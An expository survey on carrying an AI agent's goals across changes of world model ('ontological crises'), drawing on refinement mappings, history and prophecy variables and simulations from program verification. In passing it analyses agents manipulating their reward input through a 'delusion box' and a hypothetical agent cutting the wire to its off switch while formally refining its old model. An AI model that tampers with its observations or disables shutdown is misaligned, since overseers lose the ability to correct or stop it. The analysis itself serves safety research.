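# Refinement mappings as a model for carrying an AI system's goals from one world model to another

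## What goes wrong with a goal when the model it refers to is replaced?

Program verification is the part of computer science that proves programs correct. Its practitioners often prove something about a simple design (say, that two trains never share a stretch of track) and then write a much more detailed program. A refinement mapping is a function that takes each state of the detailed program to a state of the design, and it lets them carry the proof over instead of starting again. An AI agent that learns about the world faces a similar problem. Its designers state its goal in terms of one model of the world. The agent later adopts a better model, and the things the goal mentions may not appear in it. Researchers in AI safety have written about this problem since at least 2011, and a few have borrowed from verification to deal with it.

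### World models and the goals that refer to them

A world model is an agent's account of how the world works. Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) defines it as a set of possible states, which the agent does not see directly, together with two rules. The transition rule, T(z′ | z, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state z′ when the agent takes action a in state z. The observation rule, p(x | z), gives the probability that the agent sees x when the state is z. A model can fit this definition and still be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone plans well according to its map and sets the pizza down in traffic.

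The ontology of a world model is the set of states, objects and variables that its designers, or the agent itself, used to write it. (Some authors use the word for the whole model.) The goal is a utility function, which assigns each state, or each whole history of states, a number that measures how good it is. The agent picks the actions with the highest expected utility, averaged over the outcomes its model predicts.

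Most learning does not change this arrangement. When the drone sees a street sign, it shifts probability from one location to another, and the utility function still works because every location was already on its list. Levine keeps the model fixed throughout his exposition, but concedes in a footnote that real agents also revise the model itself. An agent can prepare for some revisions by treating the unknown parts of the transition rule as another hidden variable, but this covers only the alternatives that its first model could represent. If the new model contains states that the old one lacked, the utility function has no value for them, because it was defined only on the old states.

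*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for a situation in which an agent's goal is not well defined in its new model. The agent cannot plan towards that goal until something repairs it.

### Temperature and diamond

De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. For this agent, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the utility function in terms of atoms and their movement. If the agent's model is replaced with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them at all. The utility function then lacks the moving atoms it needs as input.

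Physicists solved this problem for temperature. Quantum statistical mechanics has its own definition, which agrees with the classical one wherever classical physics works well. But people had to construct that definition, and they knew what they wanted temperature for. The agent's utility function doesn't contain that knowledge.

People who learned quantum mechanics still wanted warm rooms. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what makes it hard to formalise agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that this is because everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, which a revolution in low-level physics does not change. They would also like to be able to say what happens to values when the high-level models change. An encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer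 who loses faith in God, and with it the view of life from which their goals came.

The diamond example comes from a LessWrong tutorial on what it calls ontology identification, the problem of loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world will probably change in ways its developers did not foresee. The tutorial uses diamond because the goal looks easy to define, as maximising the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This sets aside the separate difficulty of saying what humans value.

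Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their agent represents each atom as a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens. Then the agent gets experimental results that atomic physics cannot explain.

What it does next depends on which models the programmers allowed. If they allowed only universes made of classical atoms, the best surviving explanation is probably a bizarre one, an enormous computer built of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to increase the diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it is not obvious what behaviour would follow. If they allowed nuclear models too, but the utility function returns 0 whenever it finds no type-6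 tokens, the trouble takes another form. Say the agent gives probability 0.99999 to models with nuclei and 0.00001 to the leftover atomic ones. The expected utility of an action a is then

0.99999 × 0 + 0.00001 × D(a),

where D(a) is the diamond that a would produce in the atomic universes. The first term is the same for every action. So the agent's entire behaviour hangs on a hundred-thousandth of its probability, and it will act on that sliver as purposefully as it ever did. There is no error message. This seems to us the most important point in the example, because a designer might have expected an agent with a broken goal to stop.

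The sensible repair is to read "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons", but this leaves open whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons where ordinary carbon-12 has six, so it is heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The old utility function can't answer this because the old model had no neutrons. The tutorial compares this with asking whether chimpanzees are persons, where the real question is how much to care about them. The category "person" was easy to apply until people met something with some of a person's features but not others, and no further fact about chimpanzee brains settles the matter by itself.

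An agent may reorganise its internal representation only to save computing power, and a programmer who had worked out where "carbon" was in the old representation would then have to start again. The tutorial expects this to happen long before any discovery of new physics. This case is also closer to current systems, whose world models, as Levine points out, are learned in training rather than designed by engineers. The examples are idealised in that they assume an explicit utility function that someone can read. Levine cautions that an agent trained on a reward often does not end up pursuing that reward.

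### The translated goal

Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set of states in the new one. The utility function U assigns a number to each state in O₀. De Blanc's basic method is to find a function φ that maps each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, then apply U to the result. The translated goal is the composite U∘φ, a utility function on the new states.

For example, an agent models a room as cold, comfortable or hot, and its utility function gives 1 to comfortable and 0 to the other two states. The agent then learns that the two halves of the room can differ in temperature, so its new model has a fourth state, in which one half is hot and the other cold.

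| New state | Old state under φ | U∘φ |
|---|---|---|
| cold throughout | cold | 0 |
| comfortable throughout | comfortable | 1 |
| hot throughout | hot | 0 |
| half hot, half cold | comfortable (going by the average) | 1 |

Three rows are beyond dispute, but the last depends on the choice of φ. If φ goes by the average temperature, the agent may satisfy its goal by overheating one side of the room and freezing the other. De Blanc allows φ to return a probability distribution over old states, so φ could instead map an unevenly heated room to "cold" and "hot" with probability one half each, and the translated goal would give that room ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. The two versions have the same U and differ only in φ.

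The map φ always runs from the new model to the old. This is easy to get backwards. The LessWrong entry describes de Blanc's method as mapping old ontologies into new ones, which is a fair account of what happens to the goal but not of what φ does to states. The agent needs the value of a new state, but U accepts only old states, so φ has to map the new state to an old one. A function in the other direction would pick a single new state for each old one, and any new state it missed would have no value.

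*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes a goal's form from its meaning. In the framework it examines most closely, the meaning is an ordering over policies, or ways of acting, so two utility functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they give the same ordering. The paper extends this idea to world models. A driver's model of a town can leave out the bike paths, because cars cannot use them and the best route comes out the same. The paper's examples concern models that an agent simplifies for convenience, not models that turned out to be wrong, but the standard carries over well enough that a good translation can be defined as one that ranks ways of acting as the old goal would have ranked them. But the old goal gave no ranking of the lopsided room.

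### Two ways round the problem, and their price

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over percepts, the agent's own inputs, because their format stays the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could turn its actions into its observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and a program is dropped when it contradicts what the agent has seen. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Because the reward is part of the input, the goal stays the same even if a program that models quantum physics replaces one that models classical physics.

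De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the worry precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) sets out their reasoning. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r, which is less than 1, be the average reward it can expect without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P). As the agent explores and P approaches 1, using the box becomes the better choice. With r = 0.9, this happens once P passes about 0.91. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, though we find this one hard to reject for an agent that cares only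 about its reward input.

Hibbard's own proposal keeps the goal pointed at the world. The agent first learns a model q₀ from its history h of actions and observations, choosing the model that best trades off simplicity against fit. It then computes utility from the model's hidden states z:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z).

Since nobody knows q₀ when they write the goal, the goal starts as a specification, a description that the agent must match to some structure in whatever model it learns. In Hibbard's worked example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent can observe two of them. The goal is to guess "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent can also overwrite its two observations, which amounts to a delusion box. Hibbard shows that it will not do so. The variables follow a regular pattern that breaks with probability 0.01 at each step, so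 the agent would guess worse without its real observations, and its own model predicts this.

Hibbard's approach assumes that a specification will match exactly one thing in the learned model, but it may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard says that the agent may then fail, or go on learning in the hope of a match, and he accepts that the approach will not work in arbitrary environments. He thinks designers of agents for the physical world will know enough to write specifications that match what they intend, which may be true for "John Smith is healthy". He also allows that the match may change as the agent keeps learning, but he gives no rule for which changes are acceptable, and he leaves the matching algorithm out of the paper. The ontological crisis has therefore moved from the utility function to the matching step, which still needs a way to determine whether carbon-14 counts as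 "carbon".

### Why this matters for checking an agent

Suppose a safety team concludes from an agent's goal and model that the agent will never let the room exceed 30 degrees. This result is about plans over the old model's states. A month later, the agent is planning over the states of a new model. The earlier result covers the new plans only if the new states correspond to the old ones in a way that preserves the effects of actions, and the goal still refers to what it did before.

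Hibbard proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent that can modify its utility function will choose not to. This does not help much here, because the proof only shows that the formula will stay the same, and the formula never changed in the diamond example.

Software verification has a method for the analogous problem, and some work on AI goals has borrowed related ideas and terms. De Blanc used bisimulation, the idea that two systems can each simulate the other, as part of his criterion for choosing φ. Stuart Armstrong's *technical model refinement formalism* (2020) uses "refinement" for a new model that covers the old one's situations and predicts them at least as well, and carries a reward function across by the same kind of composition as U∘φ. Neither uses a refinement mapping in the verification sense, where each step of the detailed system must correspond to a permitted step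 of the design or to no step at all. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an "ontology translation" between models of what a human believes, but this is a linear function between lists of features, with no condition on steps.

The nearest worked-out use of refinement mappings is in planning research. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) relates a coarse and a detailed logical description of one agent. In its logistics example, the coarse description treats delivery as a single action, while in the detailed one the agent unloads the shipment and gets a signature. The mapping translates the condition "delivered" into "unloaded and signed for". It translates conditions from coarse to detailed, whereas φ translates states from detailed to coarse. The two are consistent, since "delivered" holds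 of the coarse state exactly when its translation holds of the detailed one. If the coarse description is a sound abstraction of the detailed one, any plan that provably achieves a coarse goal has a detailed version that achieves the translated goal. That is very close to what a learning agent would need, but people wrote both descriptions and the mapping, and neither description replaces the other. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) adopts the same definitions, also to relate two levels of description of one agent.

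Searches of arXiv found no proposal that uses refinement mappings to carry an agent's goal from an old world model to its replacement. The searches did not cover forums, where much of the discussion of ontological crises has taken place, so a sketch of such a proposal may exist there.

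## How does program verification carry a property from a design to its implementation?

### A set stored as a list

A program that tracks which lockers in a building are in use needs a set of numbers. Computer memory has no sets, so the programmer stores a list instead. To prove the program correct, one must first specify which set each list represents. Tony Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972) calls this correspondence an abstraction function. It maps each concrete state (the list) to the abstract state it represents (the set). Like the map φ, it goes from the detailed description to the coarse one.

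Write A(L) for the set of numbers that occur in the list L. Then A([4, 9]) = {4, 9}, and A([9, 4]) is the same set, because a set has no order. Suppose the program starts with an empty list. Its insert operation adds x to the end of the list unless x is already there, and its remove operation deletes the first x it comes to. The verifier has to prove three equations:

A([ ]) = ∅

A(insert(x, L)) = A(L) ∪ {x}

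A(remove(x, L)) = A(L) \ {x}

On the left side of the second and third equations, the operation changes the list, and then the map gives the set that the new list stands for. On the right side, the map gives the set first, and then the operation changes that set. The operation commutes with the map if the two sides are always equal. Insertion commutes because both sides gain exactly x if it is not already in L, and neither changes if it is.

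The third equation, for removal, fails on some lists. If L = [4, 9, 4], deleting the first 4 leaves [9, 4], which stands for {4, 9}, but removing 4 from the set leaves {9}. The program never builds such a list, because insert checks for duplicates, but the equation as written covers every list. The second half of Hoare's method, which He, Hoare and Sanders describe in *Data Refinement Refined*, deals with this through an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every operation. Here the invariant is that no number occurs twice. The empty list satisfies it and both operations preserve it, so the verifier has to prove the third equation only for lists without duplicates, where it is true.

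By induction, after any sequence of operations the list represents exactly the set that the design would contain. The verifier can then prove properties of the set, which is easy, and rely on them to hold for the program.

VDM, a later version of the method, also required every abstract value to have at least one concrete representation. Jifeng He and colleagues dropped this requirement. For an agent, dropping it would mean that the range of φ need not include every old state, since the new model may have nothing that corresponds to some of them.

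### Refinement mappings

Hoare's method suits data that a program uses one operation at a time. A railway signalling system keeps running instead of giving an answer and finishing, and its designers care about how it behaves over time. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) adapted the method to such systems, and later work treats this version as standard.

"The Existence of Refinement Mappings" describes a system by four things. Σ is its set of states, each of which has an externally visible part and an internal part. F is the set of states in which the system may start. N is the set of pairs (s, t) such that the system may step from s to t. L is a supplementary condition on whole runs, where a run is an infinite sequence of states. Together, Σ, F and N impose safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Designers normally use L for liveness,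 the requirement that something good eventually happens. For example, a queue has the safety property that elements come out in the order they went in, and the liveness property that a request to remove an element eventually succeeds if the queue is not empty.

Runs may also contain stuttering steps, in which the state stays the same. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, explain why with a clock that shows only the hour. A clock that shows hours and minutes should count as a correct implementation of it, but between two changes of the hour it takes 59 steps that change only the minutes, and these are stuttering steps for the hour clock. Abadi and Lamport therefore consider only specifications for which adding or removing stuttering steps, finitely many at each point, never changes whether a run is allowed. A run in which the system halts ends with infinitely many stuttering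 steps.

A concrete system S₁ = (Σ₁, F₁, N₁, L₁) implements, or refines, an abstract system S₂ = (Σ₂, F₂, N₂, L₂) if S₂ allows every externally visible behaviour that S₁ allows. A refinement mapping from S₁ to S₂ is a function f from Σ₁ to Σ₂ that meets four conditions:

1. f leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
2. f sends every initial state of S₁ to an initial state of S₂.
3. If S₁ can step from s to t, then either S₂ can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
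4. f sends every run that S₁ allows to a sequence of states that satisfies L₂.

The method is attractive in practice because a verifier can check conditions 1 to 3 by looking at single states and pairs of states, without reasoning about infinite runs. Condition 4 concerns whole runs, but because f works state by state, Abadi and Lamport expect local methods such as induction to be enough in most cases.

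As with the list, condition 3 has to hold only for states the system can reach. Lamport and Merz illustrate this with two systems that output the average of the numbers they have received. One stores the sum and the count, and the other stores the whole sequence. The obvious map sends a sequence to its sum and its length. But a step cannot be checked if the stored sequence contains the marker "ready", which is not a number, so the sequence has no sum. No run produces such a sequence, and an invariant excludes it.

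Condition 1 assumes that the two systems have the same visible states, but whether they do can depend on how those states are interpreted. Abadi and Lamport point out that if the design stores −3 in a register and the implementation stores the bits 1111100, we can't tell whether one implements the other until someone specifies how to read bits as integers. Those bits mean −3 under one common convention, −4 under another, and 124 as an ordinary binary number. A refinement proof starts from such a rule and does not supply it. An engineer can look up the rule for a computer register, but it is less clear who would provide one for an agent that has just replaced its model of the world.

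### Why the property carries over

Suppose a verifier has proved that every run of S₂ has some trace property P, a condition that each run either meets or breaks, such as "two trains never share a stretch of track". Suppose also that f is a refinement mapping from S₁ to S₂, and let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any run that S₁ allows.

By condition 2, f(s₀) is an initial state of S₂. By condition 3, each move from f(sᵢ) to f(sᵢ₊₁) is either a step that S₂ allows or a stuttering step. By condition 4, the sequence f(s₀), f(s₁), f(s₂), … satisfies L₂. So the sequence is a run that S₂ allows, and P holds of it. By condition 1, the original run looks the same from outside, so if P refers only to visible things, P holds of the original run too.

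P may instead refer to an internal part of the design. A signalling program might have no variable for a train's position, only counts of the axles that have passed each sensor. The function f then computes each train's position from these counts, and the proof shows that the positions computed for two trains never coincide. The concrete system satisfies P applied to f(s₀), f(s₁), and so on. This is the same kind of composition as the translated goal U∘φ, but anyone can write down U∘φ for any φ, while f has to satisfy conditions that tie it to how both systems change state.

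The argument shows that every run of S₁ corresponds to a run of S₂, but not the reverse, so S₁ may have far fewer runs. A signalling program that holds every train at red forever satisfies conditions 1 to 3, because a system that does nothing only stutters. Condition 4 excludes this program if L₂ requires that trains eventually move. Properties of a system's whole set of runs, such as secrecy, can also hold for the design but fail for the implementation.

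### When the detailed system stores too little

A refinement mapping is enough to prove that an implementation is correct, but some correct implementations have none. Lamport and Merz (2017) show this with a toy server in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, a guide for engineers who use Lamport's specification language, TLA+. A user gives the server integers one at a time. It replies Hi if the number is the largest so far, Lo if it is the smallest, Both if it is both, and None otherwise. One version, MinMax1, stores the set y of all inputs, while another, MinMax2, stores only the smallest and the largest. The inputs and replies are visible, and the stored values are internal.

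| Input | Reply | Stored by MinMax1 | Stored by MinMax2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | {1} | min 1, max 1 |
| 3 | Hi | {1, 3} | min 1, max 3 |
| 5 | Hi | {1, 3, 5} | min 1, max 5 |

MinMax1 maps easily onto MinMax2. The function returns the smallest and largest elements of y, or ∞ and −∞ while y is empty. When a new number x arrives, the smallest element of y ∪ {x} is the smaller of x and the old minimum, which is how MinMax2 updates its minimum. The maximum works the same way.

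The reverse map, from MinMax2 to MinMax1, does not exist. If the user had entered only 1 and 5, MinMax2 would have ended in the same state as in the table, with minimum 1, maximum 5 and the reply Hi. The map would have to send that one state to {1, 5} after one run and to {1, 3, 5} after the other, which no function can do. Yet MinMax2 does implement MinMax1, since an outside observer cannot tell them apart. Merz (2017), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables*, gives a simpler example in which the detailed system keeps only the maximum and the latest input. No refinement mapping exists there either, for the same reason, and Merz concludes that refinement mappings alone are incomplete as a proof method.

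The remedy is a history variable, an extra component that records what has happened without influencing it. The verifier adds a variable h to MinMax2, sets it to the empty set at the start, and adds each input to it when the server replies. No other part of the server depends on h, so hiding it gives back exactly the behaviour of MinMax2. The map to MinMax1 is now trivial, because it sets y equal to h. The verifier adds h only for the proof, so the real server never has to store it.

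If an agent's new model drops a distinction that its old model made, no function of the new states can recover it, and a goal that depends on it has no translation of the form U∘φ. The agent could keep a running record of the distinction, as h does. But a verifier's h can exist only in the proof, while an agent that chooses actions by their utility would need to store the record.

### When the design chooses too early

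History variables do not help when the abstract system makes a choice before the concrete one does. Lamport and Merz's example has two systems with identical visible behavior. Each has one visible variable x, which holds either an integer that has just been sent or a blank. SendInt1 picks an integer at the moment of sending. SendInt2 picks the next integer in advance, either at the start or when the previous one is received, and keeps it in an internal variable z until it is sent.

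To prove that SendInt1 implements SendInt2, the verifier needs to work out z from the state of SendInt1. This is impossible while x is blank, because z could be any integer and SendInt1 has not chosen one yet. A record of past states would not determine z either.

The verifier adds a prophecy variable p, which holds a guess at the next integer to be sent and starts as an arbitrary integer. The verifier also changes the send action so that it can send only p, and p takes a new arbitrary value after each send. The map sets z to p while x is blank, and to blank otherwise. Adding p does not change what an observer can see. Every run of SendInt1 is still possible, because some sequence of guesses is right each time, and p adds no new runs. A prophecy variable is a device for proofs, and Merz notes that nobody needs to be able to build one.

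Abadi and Lamport originally defined prophecy variables as history variables with time reversed. Their definition allows only finitely many guesses for each state, and a counter shows why. The machine counts 0, 1, 2, … and may either stop at some point or go on for ever. If the count cannot go past nine, adding a variable that holds the number of steps still to come is harmless. If there is no limit, every run with this variable begins with some finite number of steps to go, so every run must stop. The variable was meant to leave the machine's behaviour unchanged, but it has added a liveness property by ruling out the run that counts for ever.

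Lamport and Merz report in their 2020 paper that the original kind of prophecy variable was hard to use and that they never managed to apply it to realistic examples. The SendInt variable is of their newer kind, which predicts only the next occurrence of an action. It can range over infinitely many values because the prediction makes no difference if the action never happens again.

Abadi and Lamport describe one more obstacle, a difference in speed. Two clocks display hours and minutes and keep the seconds internally, but one advances by one second at each step and the other by ten. Rounding down to a multiple of ten maps the one-second clock onto the ten-second clock, with nine stuttering steps for every real one. No function on states maps the ten-second clock onto the one-second clock, because the ten-second clock can change its display after six steps, while the one-second clock must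 take 59 internal steps between changes. The verifier first has to add the missing steps to the ten-second clock as stuttering steps, using another auxiliary variable.

### The completeness theorem

Abadi and Lamport's main result is that if S₁ implements S₂ and three hypotheses hold, a verifier can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S₁, without changing its visible behaviour, so that a refinement mapping to S₂ exists. In the proof, the history variable records the whole run so far. The prophecy variable holds an initial segment of some run of S₂ with the same visible behaviour, and the refinement mapping returns that segment's last state.

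The hypothesis about S₁ is machine closure, which requires that every finite sequence of steps the state machine allows can be continued into a run that also satisfies L₁. This excludes a specification whose state machine permits every step and leaves L₁ to impose all the restrictions. Such a specification may implement S₂ and still fail condition 3, which compares the two systems step by step, because steps that L₁ would later have ruled out have no counterpart in S₂.

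The other two hypotheses concern S₂. Finite invisible nondeterminism means that any finite stretch of visible behaviour could come from only finitely many internal histories. This excludes a design that picks a hidden whole number n at its first step, counts up visibly, and stops after n steps. The design can count to any number but never counts forever, so the unlimited hidden choice introduces a liveness requirement into what looks like a plain state machine. To map a simpler counter onto this design, a prophecy variable would have to predict n from infinitely many possible values.

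Internal continuity, the subtlest of the three conditions, requires that whenever S₂ forbids a complete run, one can tell from the run's entire visible part, even if infinite, and some finite portion of the run that includes its internal part. Abadi and Lamport's counterexample is a design with a visible counter and an internal label that never changes. The label must be "true" if the counter eventually stops and "false" if it never does. A plain counter with no internal state implements this design, but no history or prophecy variable yields a refinement mapping. Every run that stops must carry the label "true", however late it stops. Because the prophecy variable allows only finitely many guesses for each state, one can choose runs that stop later and later and whose beginnings agree for longer and longer. In the limit, these beginnings form a run that counts forever and still has the label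 "true", which the design forbids.

If S₂ imposes only a safety property, its designers can always write it so that the hypotheses about S₂ hold, and S₁ always has an equivalent machine-closed form. One can therefore use refinement mappings to prove any safety property, given suitable specifications. Abadi and Lamport say they do not know whether a similar result holds for liveness properties in general.

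Later work removed the hypotheses by allowing stronger guesses. In Merz's sketch, the verifier introduces a constant that stands for the entire run, including its future, and a history variable that counts steps. Each possible run has a matching run of the abstract system, and the map returns the state of that matching run at the current step. This settles the question in theory but gives little help in finding a map, because the argument assumes that the matching abstract run exists.

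### Simulations and bisimulation

A verifier can often avoid auxiliary variables by using a relation instead of a function, so that one concrete state can correspond to several abstract states. Nancy Lynch and Frits Vaandrager, whose work in the 1990s established much of the current terminology, distinguish forward and backward simulations.

In a forward simulation, every initial concrete state is related to at least one initial abstract state. Whenever s is related to u and the concrete system steps from s to t, the abstract system can go from u, in zero or more steps with the same visible effect, to some state v related to t. A refinement mapping, leaving aside its liveness condition, is the special case in which every concrete state is related to exactly one abstract state. For the MinMax server, we can relate each pair (min, max) to every set with that minimum and maximum. Adding any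 new number to any of those sets gives a set with the updated minimum and maximum. So there is a forward simulation from MinMax2 to MinMax1, and the proof needs no history variable.

A backward simulation works from the end of a step to its beginning. Every concrete state must be related to at least one abstract state, and every abstract state related to an initial concrete state must itself be initial. If the concrete system steps from s to t, and t is related to v, then the abstract system must be able to reach v from some u related to s. In the SendInt example, the relation pairs the blank state of SendInt1 with the blank states of SendInt2 for every possible z. When SendInt1 sends 7, the abstract state after the step has one suitable predecessor, the blank state with z = 7, which is in the relation. A forward simulation would have to fix z before the number is known, say as 5, and could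 not then match the step in which SendInt1 sends 7. Forward simulations thus serve the same purpose as history variables, and backward simulations serve the same purpose as prophecy variables.

He, Hoare and Sanders call the two kinds of simulation downwards and upwards. They proved that either kind is enough to show that one data type refines another, and that whenever one data type refines another, some combination of the two kinds can be used to prove it. They also require an upwards simulation to be finitary, the same restriction that Abadi and Lamport place on guesses. The SendInt relation meets this requirement if the messages come from a finite range, such as the digits 0 to 9.

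A bisimulation is a single relation that is a forward simulation in both directions. This is a stricter condition than having the same visible behaviours. SendInt1 and SendInt2 have the same visible behaviours but are not bisimilar, because SendInt2 with z = 5 can send only 5 next, while SendInt1 can send anything. De Blanc's criterion for choosing φ draws on bisimulation. Refinement is a weaker requirement, because the concrete system may have fewer options than the abstract one at every point.

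### A full-scale case: the seL4 kernel

The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and passes messages between programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, published a proof of its functional correctness, meaning that its C code does only what its specification allows. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, checked every step.

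The proof has three layers. The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does but leaves some choices open, such as which thread the scheduler picks next. The executable specification, which the team generated from a Haskell prototype, fixes the data structures and algorithms. The bottom layer is the C code, translated into Isabelle's logic. The team proved by forward simulation that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Refinements chain together, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. An agent that replaced its world model several times would need the maps between its models to chain together in the same way.

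seL4's abstract specification is about 4,900 lines long and its C code about 8,700. The proof, including its libraries, is about 200,000 lines long, roughly 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years.

The 2009 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and about 600 lines of assembly language are correct. It also assumes that the team's mathematical account of C is accurate. If that account were wrong about some feature of the language, every step of the proof would still pass the checker, but the running kernel could do something that the abstract specification forbids.

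## Which kinds of goal does a refinement proof preserve?

A refinement mapping preserves trace properties, such as "never let the room exceed 30 degrees". Other goals concern what remains possible, or how outcomes vary across all the runs a system might produce. Maximising expected utility is one of these, because an expectation is an average over runs.

### "Never" and "eventually"

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a safety property as one that forbids a bad thing that shows up within a finite time and that no later event can remedy. For example, a program must not write to the network after it has read a file. A liveness property requires a good thing that is still possible whatever has happened so far, such as a reply to every request. Every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property, so a verifier can handle them separately.

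Goals of the "never" form require the least of φ, which only has to satisfy the conditions on initial states and on steps. The guarantee carries over as translated by φ. If φ averages the temperatures of the two halves of the room, an agent that could never let the room exceed 30 degrees in the old model will never let the average exceed 30 degrees in the new one.

The goal "deliver the parcel eventually" also needs a separate proof of progress, to rule out a drone that waits forever, like the signalling program that holds every train at red. The proof usually relies on a fairness assumption, for instance that a crossing where the drone waits will eventually clear.

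*On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an implementation that matches its design except that it can fail to make progress. Two threads each add a number to a shared counter. In the design, an addition is a single step, so both threads finish. In the implementation, a thread loads the current value and then tries to store the new one, and the store fails if the other thread has loaded the value in the meantime. A scheduler that keeps alternating the two loads can make every store fail, so neither thread ever finishes. A forward simulation from the implementation to the design still exists, because it can match each failed attempt with a stuttering step. The paper rules out such cases by also requiring a quantity that decreases at every stuttering step and cannot decrease forever. No such quantity exists for this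 counter, so the proof correctly fails.

A designer can avoid the progress argument by setting a deadline. "Deliver the parcel by Friday" is a safety property, because if the parcel hasn't arrived, the goal fails at a definite moment, midnight on Friday. But the old model then has to represent time.

### Goals that count steps

Refinement ignores stuttering steps, so a goal that depends on the number of steps can change when a new model describes the same events in more detail. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for delivering a parcel or 0.5 points for going home at once, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. In the old model, delivery takes one step and is worth 0.9, so the agent delivers. The new model divides the same delivery into ten steps, so it is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the agent goes home. The map between the two models may still be a valid refinement mapping, with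 nine of the ten steps being stuttering steps.

The remedy is to include whatever the goal counts in the state. If the old state includes the time of day, the utility function can discount by the hour, and φ passes the time through unchanged. Engineers do this routinely in specifications. *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes a counter whose state records the latest operation. Two consecutive increments would otherwise look the same as one increment followed by a stuttering step, so the author adds a true-or-false flag that flips at each operation.

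### Goals about what remains possible

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. A linear-time formula describes a single run, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". A branching-time formula describes a state and all the futures that could follow from it, so it can also state that some run leads to a given outcome. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that can always terminate from its initial state but does not have to, a property that no linear-time formula can express. Linear-time formulas can easily express that every run eventually reaches good states and stays in them, but formulas of ordinary branching-time logic cannot. The logic CTL* includes both kinds of formula.

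Which formulas carry over depends on the relation between the two systems. Suppose for now that related states agree on every fact the formulas mention, and that one abstract step matches each concrete step. If the abstract system simulates the concrete one, anything true of every abstract run is true of every concrete run, as with a refinement mapping. This covers all of linear-time logic and the branching-time formulas that refer only to "every run". Statements about "some run" carry over in the other direction, from the concrete system to the abstract one. A bisimulation preserves both kinds, and therefore all of CTL*. Conversely, in systems with finitely many states, states that satisfy the same branching-time formulas are bisimilar. If the relation allows stuttering, the formulas cannot use the operator "at the next step", and the relation must not match an endless series of real steps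 in one system with no movement in the other.

A refinement proof can fail to preserve a goal such as "the operator can always switch the agent off". In the old model, the operator may press a button at any moment, and the agent stops. The new model also represents the wire to the button, and the agent has cut it. In the runs that remain, the agent keeps working. The old model allows all of these runs, since the operator need not press the button. The new system therefore refines the old one, because a refinement may remove possibilities, even though the operator can no longer stop the agent. To preserve the goal, a verifier would also have to prove that the new system can match the old one's runs in which the agent stops.

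### Secrets and averages

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word "hyperproperty" for a condition on the whole set of a system's runs. Their standard example is secrecy. One run cannot show that a program leaks a secret, because the leak is a difference between runs that start from different secrets.

A specification might let a program output 0 or 1 whatever the secret bit is. Someone who sees the output learns nothing about the secret, because it could still be either value. A program that always outputs the secret meets this specification, but its output reveals the secret.

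| Secret bit | Output | Does the specification allow this run? | Does the program produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The specification allows every run that the program produces, so the program is a correct refinement, but its output always reveals the secret. This is called the refinement paradox. The specification protected the secret by also allowing two other runs, and refinement permits an implementer to drop them.

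Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every subset of those runs. Secrecy in the table is not subset-closed, and neither is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. If half the runs take 0.2 seconds and half take 1.6, the mean is 0.9 seconds, which meets a limit of one second. A refinement that keeps only the slow runs raises the mean to 1.6 seconds and breaks the limit.

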